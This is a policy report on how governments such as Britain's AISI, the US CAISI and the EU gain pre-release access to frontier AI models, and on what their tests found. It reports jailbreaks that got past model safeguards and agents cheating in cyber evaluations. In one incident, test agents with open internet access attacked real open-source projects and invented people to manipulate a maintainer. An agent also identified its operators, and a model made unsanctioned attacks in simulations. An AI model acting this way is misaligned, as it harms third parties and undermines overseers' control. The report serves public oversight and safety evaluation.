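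Governments have also made agreements with one another. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) describes a May 2026 agreement under which Australia and Britain will share information on new AI capabilities and testing methods. Britain's October agreement with Canada has similar aims. Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and Britain, CAISI and AISI are to work on measurement and standards and exchange staff. Through such agreements, a government can share what its own testers know, but it cannot pass on a company's model without the company's consent.

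South Korea's AI law applies directly to some foreign developers. Large ones must appoint a representative in the country, and those with the most powerful models must assess the risks and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is too small to matter to a frontier developer. Singapore and India have relied on voluntary guidelines, so their institutes depend on what developers choose to offer.

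### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump created another route to testing on June 2, 2026. White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order, is mainly about cyberattacks and gives the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence service. It works as follows:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
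2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

This period ends when the model goes to the first outside partners, which may be long before its public release, though many summaries describe it as 30 days of testing before release. The order therefore gives American officials access first. If AISI counts as a trusted partner, a developer that follows the order would give it access only after the US government had finished testing. Otherwise, the order leaves AISI's position unclear.

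The 30-day period was a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR, shows that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. Chatham House also mentions reports that technology companies lobbied against a longer period. By the timetable AISI used in 2024, a month is enough for automated tests and some expert red-teaming, but probably too short for a study of whether a model helps people carry out an attack.

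The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory license for new models, but it gives developers little protection. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that officials need to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for replying. A company also has little basis for disputing the NSA's decision, because the evidence is classified and the order sets no standard for making that decision.

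Officials had 60 days to write the detailed framework. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, 28 organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish it. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argued that early access gives the government power to restrict what the public can use, and that showing the rules only to the largest companies disadvantages smaller ones.

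Foreign governments have their own reason to want the framework's text, because until the White House publishes it, AISI and its counterparts cannot know from public documents whether a developer that joins is still free to work with them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the system "de facto" licensing and includes, in its list of questions outsiders cannot answer, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other countries.

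### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the whole process.

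The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies already followed several of the accord's recommendations, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*.

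The accord had no timetable until December 3, when the White House announced that each company would form its internal team, hire an auditor and publish a plan for technical controls by December 31, 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, adds that minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and that companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor has examined any model.

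The accord gives government testers nothing new. Each company chooses its auditors, who report to its board rather than to CAISI. The accord also covers a different group of companies from CAISI's agreements, since Microsoft has a testing agreement but did not sign the accord. If the auditors are competent and independent, though, developers could need foreign testers less.

### What the EU can demand

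The EU's AI Act requires a company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, can demand documents and information. If these do not settle whether the company is complying, or if the Commission's scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. The evaluation can include access to source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

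These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies until August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the international law firm CMS, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a developer with sales of $50 billion. A company can incur this fine by refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model. California also requires large frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, but its maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the law doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model.

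The Code of Practice explains how a company can meet the Act's general duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show that it complies with the Act. CMS says signatories, including Anthropic, must complete a full assessment of systemic risks two weeks before putting a model on the EU market, and may release it only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. In most cases they must also bring in independent outside evaluators. The AI Office receives a report on how the company reached its judgment.

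The Act is weakest before release, which is when AISI has done its best-known work. Its duties apply mainly to models placed on the EU market, and it exempts earlier research, testing and development, except testing in real-world conditions. CMS thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on this exemption for Claude Mythos, which it gave to selected companies to find and fix flaws in important software. That would be a generous reading, because those companies were working on software that people already used.

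A second gap is that the Act may not reach models kept off the EU market. It extends to AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but CMS considers it unclear whether that includes a model that its developer blocks in Europe and someone elsewhere uses to attack European computers. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers in California has even less connection to the EU market. The Commission can therefore demand much more than AISI once a model is on sale in the EU, but while a developer is deciding whether to release a model, it may have to rely on voluntary cooperation, as AISI does.

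China's binding rules have a similar limit, because they exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment if their services could shape public opinion. Regulators can inspect these companies, demand explanations of their training data and algorithms, and suspend their services. The rules concern political content at least as much as the dangers that AISI tests for.

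### What a British law could change

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and would need legislation to get it. Without risking a fine, a developer can give testers three days instead of three weeks, withhold the version without safeguards, or release the model before testing is finished.

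Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. It could also require companies with British offices to hand over documents, and give AISI the right to publish its findings after a fixed period. AISI's access would then not depend on whether a chief executive found it useful, and a developer could not quietly reduce it after a critical report.

A law would give the government much less control over a model that its developer had not offered to anyone in Britain. The clause the government proposed in October for its cybersecurity bill reportedly covers AI companies anywhere in the world, but enforcing such a power abroad would be harder than writing it into law. In October 2025, the British regulator Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer its requests for information. 4chan refused to pay and had already sued Ofcom in an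 American court.

Britain can enforce a law more easily against frontier developers than against 4chan, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices and customers there. How much the law can require of them depends on how much they value those offices and customers. A company might accept two weeks of testing to keep its British sales, but would be less likely to accept a law that let Britain delay its release in every country. Reynolds's fear that developers would leave is therefore a stronger argument against a strict law than against a modest one.

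### How export controls override a promise

American export-control law can restrict technology as well as goods, and it can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic said that the government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The directive applied to foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers rather than try to sort them by nationality.

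Such a directive, read literally, covers a British official at AISI as much as a customer in Brazil. Suppose Google had promised AISI a new model for March and the US Commerce Department issued a directive in February. Google could withdraw its offer without breaking a contract, because its memorandum is not binding. A binding contract would hardly help AISI, since willful violations of export-control law can bring fines of $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. If a British law also required Google to provide the model, the company would have to break one country's law or stop selling the model in Britain, and it would almost certainly obey the American law.

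The US government may not need a formal directive to stop developers from sharing new models with AISI. It stopped them for 17 days from late September. Butcher reported that this was an order, whereas Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe a request. A company that sells to federal agencies and has seen what happened to Anthropic has good reason to comply with either.

An exemption from US export controls would therefore protect AISI more than a firmer promise from any developer. The clause on the two institutes in the US–UK technology memorandum includes no such exemption. Export controls can do little, however, about a model whose weights are already public.

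The table compares the formal position of each jurisdiction in early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Legal basis | Timing | Depth of access | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary agreements and the June 2026 order | Before and after release, with up to 30 days before other trusted partners under the order | Often without safeguards, sometimes in classified settings | None |
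| European Union | AI Act, with a voluntary Code of Practice | Mainly once a model is on the EU market | Documents, the model and source code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Britain | Voluntary memoranda, with inspection powers proposed | Not specified | "Priority technical access" from Google DeepMind, otherwise not specified | None |
| China | Binding rules on public AI services | Before and after public launch | Training data, algorithms and technical help | Fines or suspension of the service |
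| South Korea | AI law | Mainly for models in use in the country | Risk assessments and other documents | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period |
| Japan | Voluntary memorandum with Anthropic | Not specified | Evaluation methods | None |
| Australia | Voluntary memoranda with Anthropic and Britain | Not specified | Shared information and testing methods | None |
| Canada | Partnership with Britain | Not specified | Shared findings and testing methods | None |
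| Singapore and India | Voluntary guidelines | Whenever a developer agrees | Whatever a developer offers | None |

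## What government tests found and what developers changed

The agreements guarantee testers little, but the institutes have tested dozens of models and told developers what they found. On several occasions, a developer has confirmed that it repaired a safeguard after a government report. In the best-documented cases, no developer has said that a report made it delay or cancel a release.

### Repairs that developers confirm

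Anthropic has come closest to confirming that government tests influenced a developer's safeguards. In September 2025, it described its work with AISI and CAISI on the filters that screen conversations with its models for dangerous content. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Anthropic said the discovery prompted it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique. It did not separate the British testers' contribution from the Americans', or say whether its own staff would have found the weakness a little later.

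OpenAI's own account of GPT-5 does not fully support CEPA's claim that the company fixed every flaw AISI found before release. In September 2025, OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and that these had led to engineering fixes and better-trained filters. But in its system card for GPT-5 (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI wrote that one of AISI's jailbreaks evaded every layer of protection and that it was still fixing the flaw. It expected its monitoring to catch anyone who tried to develop the same technique.

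AISI therefore improved GPT-5's safeguards, but OpenAI knew of at least one remaining flaw when it released the model. CEPA also overstates the danger when it writes that the flaws would have allowed users to develop biological weapons. A jailbreak shows that a model will answer a dangerous question, but it doesn't show that the person asking could build a weapon.

In 2025, OpenAI credited CAISI with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and said it fixed them within one business day. Such a quick repair costs a developer very little, so cases like this show that companies act on useful information from governments, but not that they would accept advice that cost them a month of sales.

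In spring 2026, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, according to the technology site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safety system several times. AISI's finding probably led to these changes, since OpenAI apparently had not found the jailbreak itself, or at least had not blocked it. AISI could not check whether the final version held up because the version OpenAI deployed had a configuration problem, and no other outside tester has confirmed that the changes worked.

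### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

AISI's best-known test measured how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack without its safeguards. AISI published the results within a week of Anthropic announcing the model on April 7, 2026.

The main test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practice attacks. AISI explains in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the attack has 32 steps, from exploring a small company's network to taking it over completely, and that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts, and no earlier model had ever finished it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

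The model failed on a second range, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office network that leads to the industrial equipment, so AISI drew no conclusion about the model's ability to attack that equipment.

The three successes came on a network with no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. CEPA described the same evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure", but AISI had not found that it could.

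In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The industrial range result is the more convincing sign of progress, since no model had finished that range before. The rise from three successes to six on the company network is weak evidence because each version had only ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still come out that far ahead nearly one time in five.

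These results probably did not determine who could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic had already restricted the model when AISI published them, and AISI's post does not mention any earlier advice to the company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores and was the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks. The Decoder noted that OpenAI had put it into ChatGPT and on general sale while Anthropic was still limiting Mythos to a small group.

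### The test that reached real people

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. They soon found that an AI agent under test had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, describes how this happened.

AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it left their internet access on and switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people and organizations: 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, the agent invented several people to persuade a software project's volunteer maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world, but concedes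 that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Staff shut down all the runs within an hour of the alert. Later that day, AISI cut off every user's access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI has not said how long the pause lasted, but testing cannot have stopped entirely for more than about five weeks, because OpenAI published new AISI results on September 3.

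AISI accepted part of the blame. It had set up some tasks wrongly, so the agents believed they could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the runs live. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

In April, AISI reported that an agent in a sealed test environment had identified the organization running it and one of the operators. On July 21, four days before the first of the 19 actions, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The programmer Simon Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet connection and the missing filters.

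The incident damaged AISI's claim to special competence, though other testers had made similar mistakes. In August, OpenAI said that Irregular, a private testing company, had accidentally left models with internet access, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. Anthropic later published a review of four incidents in which Claude models reached the internet during tests that the company had meant to isolate. Unlike these companies, AISI had opened the connection on purpose.

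AISI promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that agents could solve each task in the intended way. It also planned an independent review by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. On October 1, it described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Three weeks later, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

OpenAI continued to give AISI unreleased models. Anthropic withheld its next Mythos model from AISI in September without giving a public reason, and British officials blamed American protectionism, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. No public information links that decision to the incident.

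### From the incident to GPT-6 Astra

AISI based a new test on its accident. It placed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations of a difficult hacking challenge where earlier attempts had failed and the internet seemed to be available by mistake. Other AI models simulated the outside world, so nothing the agent did could reach a real person. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the findings.

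Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 simulations (12%) when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This suggests that clearer instructions prevent most of the behavior but not all. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. AISI noted that the model often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real network. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI released the model.

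OpenAI published this unflattering result in its safety report, but did not say there that the result had changed the model, its safeguards or its release date. It attributed its stricter internal controls to the July attack by its own agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. As for hackers' jailbreaks, OpenAI said it had found new ones in its own searches and had taken measures against them.

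OpenAI and AISI also gave different impressions of Astra. In the summary that opens the card, OpenAI described Astra as better than its predecessor at "staying within its authorized scope". OpenAI had replayed about 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and found 34 serious flags for misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On September 28, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both can be true, because a model may behave better in everyday programming and worse on a nearly impossible hacking task. Without AISI, the public would have heard mainly about the improvement, so its testing was useful even if OpenAI changed nothing because of it.

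### The December results

By then, AISI needed a harder cyber range. It spent five months building one, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, which contained a vulnerable path for models to find, Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberate way in, as AISI explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

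The range did not last. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the following figures:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive.

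AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than AISI had intended. Even so, the results differ greatly from April's. AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the models found routes into the network that nobody had placed there.

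AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in the company's safety framework. The case that AISI influenced the decision would be much stronger if OpenAI had first given Astra a lower rating and raised it after seeing AISI's results. But OpenAI had already said in August that its own early tests could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, and it confirmed the rating in the September system card. OpenAI's experts had watched Astra break into a widely used web browser without human guidance. Irregular, the private tester, had found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

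AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, shortly before its release. OpenAI could have seen some of the results before the launch, but the model's predecessor already had the top rating. The December publication probably mattered more to people outside OpenAI. The NCSC used it to tell organizations to reassess their defences immediately, which is close to the warning role the British government first imagined for the institute.

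### CAISI's tests and the smaller institutes

CAISI has said more publicly about Chinese models than about any others. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. It found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also far more likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous, a warning aimed more at buyers than at DeepSeek's engineers.

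In July 2026, CAISI and the AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. AISI had also separately tested two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those two models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

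The tests came too late to affect the release of these models, which anyone can already download, but they can help governments estimate how long they have to prepare for dangerous abilities. If open models are four to seven months behind, a government that sees a dangerous ability in a closed American model has roughly that long before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

It is harder to tell whether CAISI is as frank about American models. In 2024, under its first name, it published results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with AISI. It later found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI made them public. It is also unclear how frank AISI is about Google DeepMind, which is also based in London. From February 2024 to October 2026, AISI's blog headlines named models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, but none from Google. That could mean that AISI is lenient, that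 Google restricts publication, or that AISI reports on Google's models elsewhere.

Smaller institutes have mostly worked on testing methods. In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore's institute led tests of whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist fraud, while AISI led the tests on cybersecurity. Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission also took part. The participants wanted to learn how to test agents reliably, and they put little weight on the scores, so developers got few findings to act on. A small country can help design a test that others adopt, but this is little evidence of influence over any particular model.

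### What a count of vulnerabilities shows

Cavanaugh and Camilleri state that AISI has found "dozens of vulnerabilities" in frontier models before release, citing the British science department's annual report for 2025–26. They treat this count, which is the government's main official claim about results, as evidence that the institute has been highly effective.

The count shows that AISI had real access, since testers who received models too late, or only in their commercial form, would have had trouble finding dozens of flaws before release. It also shows that developers submitted models with weaknesses that a capable outsider could find.

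The number of flaws found does not show how serious they were. One vulnerability might let a user extract a rude joke, while another might defeat every protection against weapons advice. Testers can also disagree about what counts as a flaw. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted a jailbreak only if it opened up enough forbidden behavior without making the model much less capable, and four private companies found none that met that standard. A tester with a lower threshold might have reported several from the same work.

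The total also depends on how testers divide up what they find. AISI's incident report, for example, lists 19 unsanctioned actions but explains that they were not 19 separate incidents and that most came from one agent's sustained effort. Someone could accurately describe the same events as 19 actions, 10 runs or one major failure. If ten jailbreaks exploit the same weakness in a filter, counting jailbreaks instead of weaknesses makes the testers look ten times as productive.

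A vulnerability that AISI found may also remain unfixed, as at least one did when OpenAI launched GPT-5. The count also doesn't distinguish flaws that the developer would have found alone. OpenAI used the equivalent of at least 200,000 hours of computing on an older type of AI chip to attack Astra's safeguards, and its staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal rules behind its filters. OpenAI would surely have found some of the flaws that a government institute reports, but it would probably have missed others, as the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 suggests.

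A more useful official record would list, for each serious finding, when AISI reported it, whether the developer already knew about it, when the developer fixed it and whether AISI tested the fix. The record could omit technical details and appear after the model's release. Without this information, a rising number of findings could mean that AISI had become better at testing, that models had become less secure, or that AISI had tested more models.

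### Whether testers arrive too late

The public usually learns what government testers found after a model is already in use.

| Model | Released | First separate report by an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 22, 2024 | November 19, 2024 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 5, 2024 | December 18, 2024 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026, to selected companies | Within a week |
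| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 28, 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 | December 1, 2026 |

Developers hear AISI's findings before they are published, and OpenAI printed the main findings on Astra on the day of release, so late publication does not mean that developers were advised late. The short testing periods are more concerning. AISI's cyber test of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days. Apollo Research, a private tester in London, had three days with GPT-6 Astra and warned that, because the testing was so short, the model's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence that it was safe.

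Official inquiries have paid more attention to access than to results. In May 2024, the House of Commons science committee said it was concerned by reports that AISI could not get access to some unreleased models, and asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. The National Audit Office audits the science department's accounts, but a spending audit cannot show whether a vulnerability was serious.

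The Ada Lovelace Institute studied model evaluations in 2024, partly through interviews with developers and testers. It warned that companies could game the tests and that a good score does not mean a product is safe in use. It has since called AISI's work "world-leading", according to CEPA. The developers who praised AISI to CFG explained why they chose to work with it, but not what they changed afterwards. None of this research traces a finding through to a company's release decision.

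The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex said that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", as The Next Web reported, and wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "unserious" to build a British AI strategy on AISI beyond the next two years. McBride's argument is about American politics rather than the quality of the tests.

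Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, defended AISI's value. Brundage thinks it has more overall capacity than CAISI and called Anthropic's decision to withhold a model from AISI a "worrying precedent". Experience inside a developer makes this opinion useful, but Brundage did not cite a release that AISI had changed.

The public record supports the critics on releases and AISI's defenders on safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have repaired protections after hearing from government testers, and at least some of those repairs would probably have come later, or not at all, without the testers. The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 followed a finding about its safeguards, but the US government ordered it, and AISI has no power to order a withdrawal.

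## Access granted, refused and withdrawn in 2026

AISI could test an unreleased model only if its developer agreed, and during 2026 the US government began to influence whether American developers could agree. Access changed several times that year for some governments and companies but not others. These changes were natural experiments, events that allow comparisons no researcher designed. If a developer admits one government's testers and refuses another's, a difference between the two governments may explain why. The comparisons from 2026 are rough because the governments usually differed in several ways at once, but they show what happened when those who controlled access granted, refused or withdrew it.

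### Britain tests Mythos while the EU waits

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and about 40 other organizations so they could strengthen their defenses. AISI also received access and published results within a week. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute had already acted on what it found.

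EU officials had much less access to Mythos. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. The EU AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the code of practice, but did not answer when asked whether it had access. The EU has a far larger market than Britain and a binding AI law, which suggests that neither is enough to secure early access.

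The Decoder's explanation is that the EU had no testing body that could work with Anthropic at the same technical level. The AI Office had more than 125 staff but had struggled to fill senior posts, and its rigid pay scales and slow hiring put off candidates from industry. AISI could pay more than normal government rates and had recruited researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when a model refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, AISI's testers used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe.

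Anthropic has also said that it values this kind of help, and in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) it credited government testers with deep expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and intelligence. But it has not said why it gave Mythos Preview to AISI and not to an EU body. AISI had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024, so the company may have chosen a familiar partner without comparing testers' skills. A new EU institute with equally good staff might still have had to wait for access.

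Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, gave Politico another explanation, based on EU law. She said the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released Mythos on its market. On this view, the EU's market would have mattered more if Anthropic had wanted to sell the model there. The Decoder notes that under EU guidelines, even internal use of a model can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service in the EU. Under either reading, the Commission could not yet enforce these rules in April.

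Britain's alliance with the United States is a weaker explanation for what happened in April. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but so do Canada and Australia. In an August interview, Narayan told Reuters journalist Sandle that AISI had pre-release access to almost every Western frontier model and that only the United States had anything similar. A minister has reasons to say this, but if it is true, belonging to Five Eyes was not enough to get a country this kind of access.

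The gap in access may not have harmed the EU much at first. Hans de Vries, a former member of the management board of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told a European Parliament hearing on May 6 that models like Mythos were not "security's doomsday", and that companies were already using weaker models to find and repair flaws. EU officials could also read AISI's published results, but they had no chance to ask their own questions, for example about software that European hospitals or power companies rely on.

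### How ENISA got access

Anthropic declined an invitation to the May 6 hearing because it came at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told the committee that talks with the company had not produced access. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission was by then publicly citing its coming powers. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that once enforcement began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos if needed. During May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups also called for ENISA to have the model. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Commission officials planned to ask for access in person in San Francisco at the end of the month.

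OpenAI took advantage of its rival's difficulty. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led the discussions for the company, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to a new model that could find and exploit software flaws. He said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. The Commission could not have compelled OpenAI to provide access at that point, but a company that wants European governments as customers has an obvious reason to be helpful, especially when its main competitor looks unhelpful. Competition for the EU's market may therefore have led to this offer without the EU using its law.

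In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to let ENISA test Mythos. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2. On September 10, 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing that model's successor, Mythos 5. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it had received within about a week of the model's September 3 release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

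It is unclear how much the law contributed. Anthropic granted access to Mythos 39 days after the Commission gained its powers, which suggests it was responding to them, but it had agreed in principle before August. It may have agreed because it knew the powers were coming, or because the members of parliament had embarrassed it. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with the company, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The Commission has not said whether it would have got the model without the pressure. The US government may have caused some of the delay, since it barred foreigners from Mythos 5 for part of June and Anthropic was still consulting it about international partners afterwards.

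The EU's position was still weaker in September than AISI's had been in April. Abdullahi (2026) notes in *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* that ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the newer version Anthropic had launched on September 1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, so ENISA may have been testing a version with more safeguards than AISI's. AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and Britain appears to have seen that model before the EU did, although OpenAI had been courting Brussels for months.

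### The June export-control order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, and the company switched them off for everyone.

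The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, shared the finding with the government, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei then had a series of tense calls with officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross.

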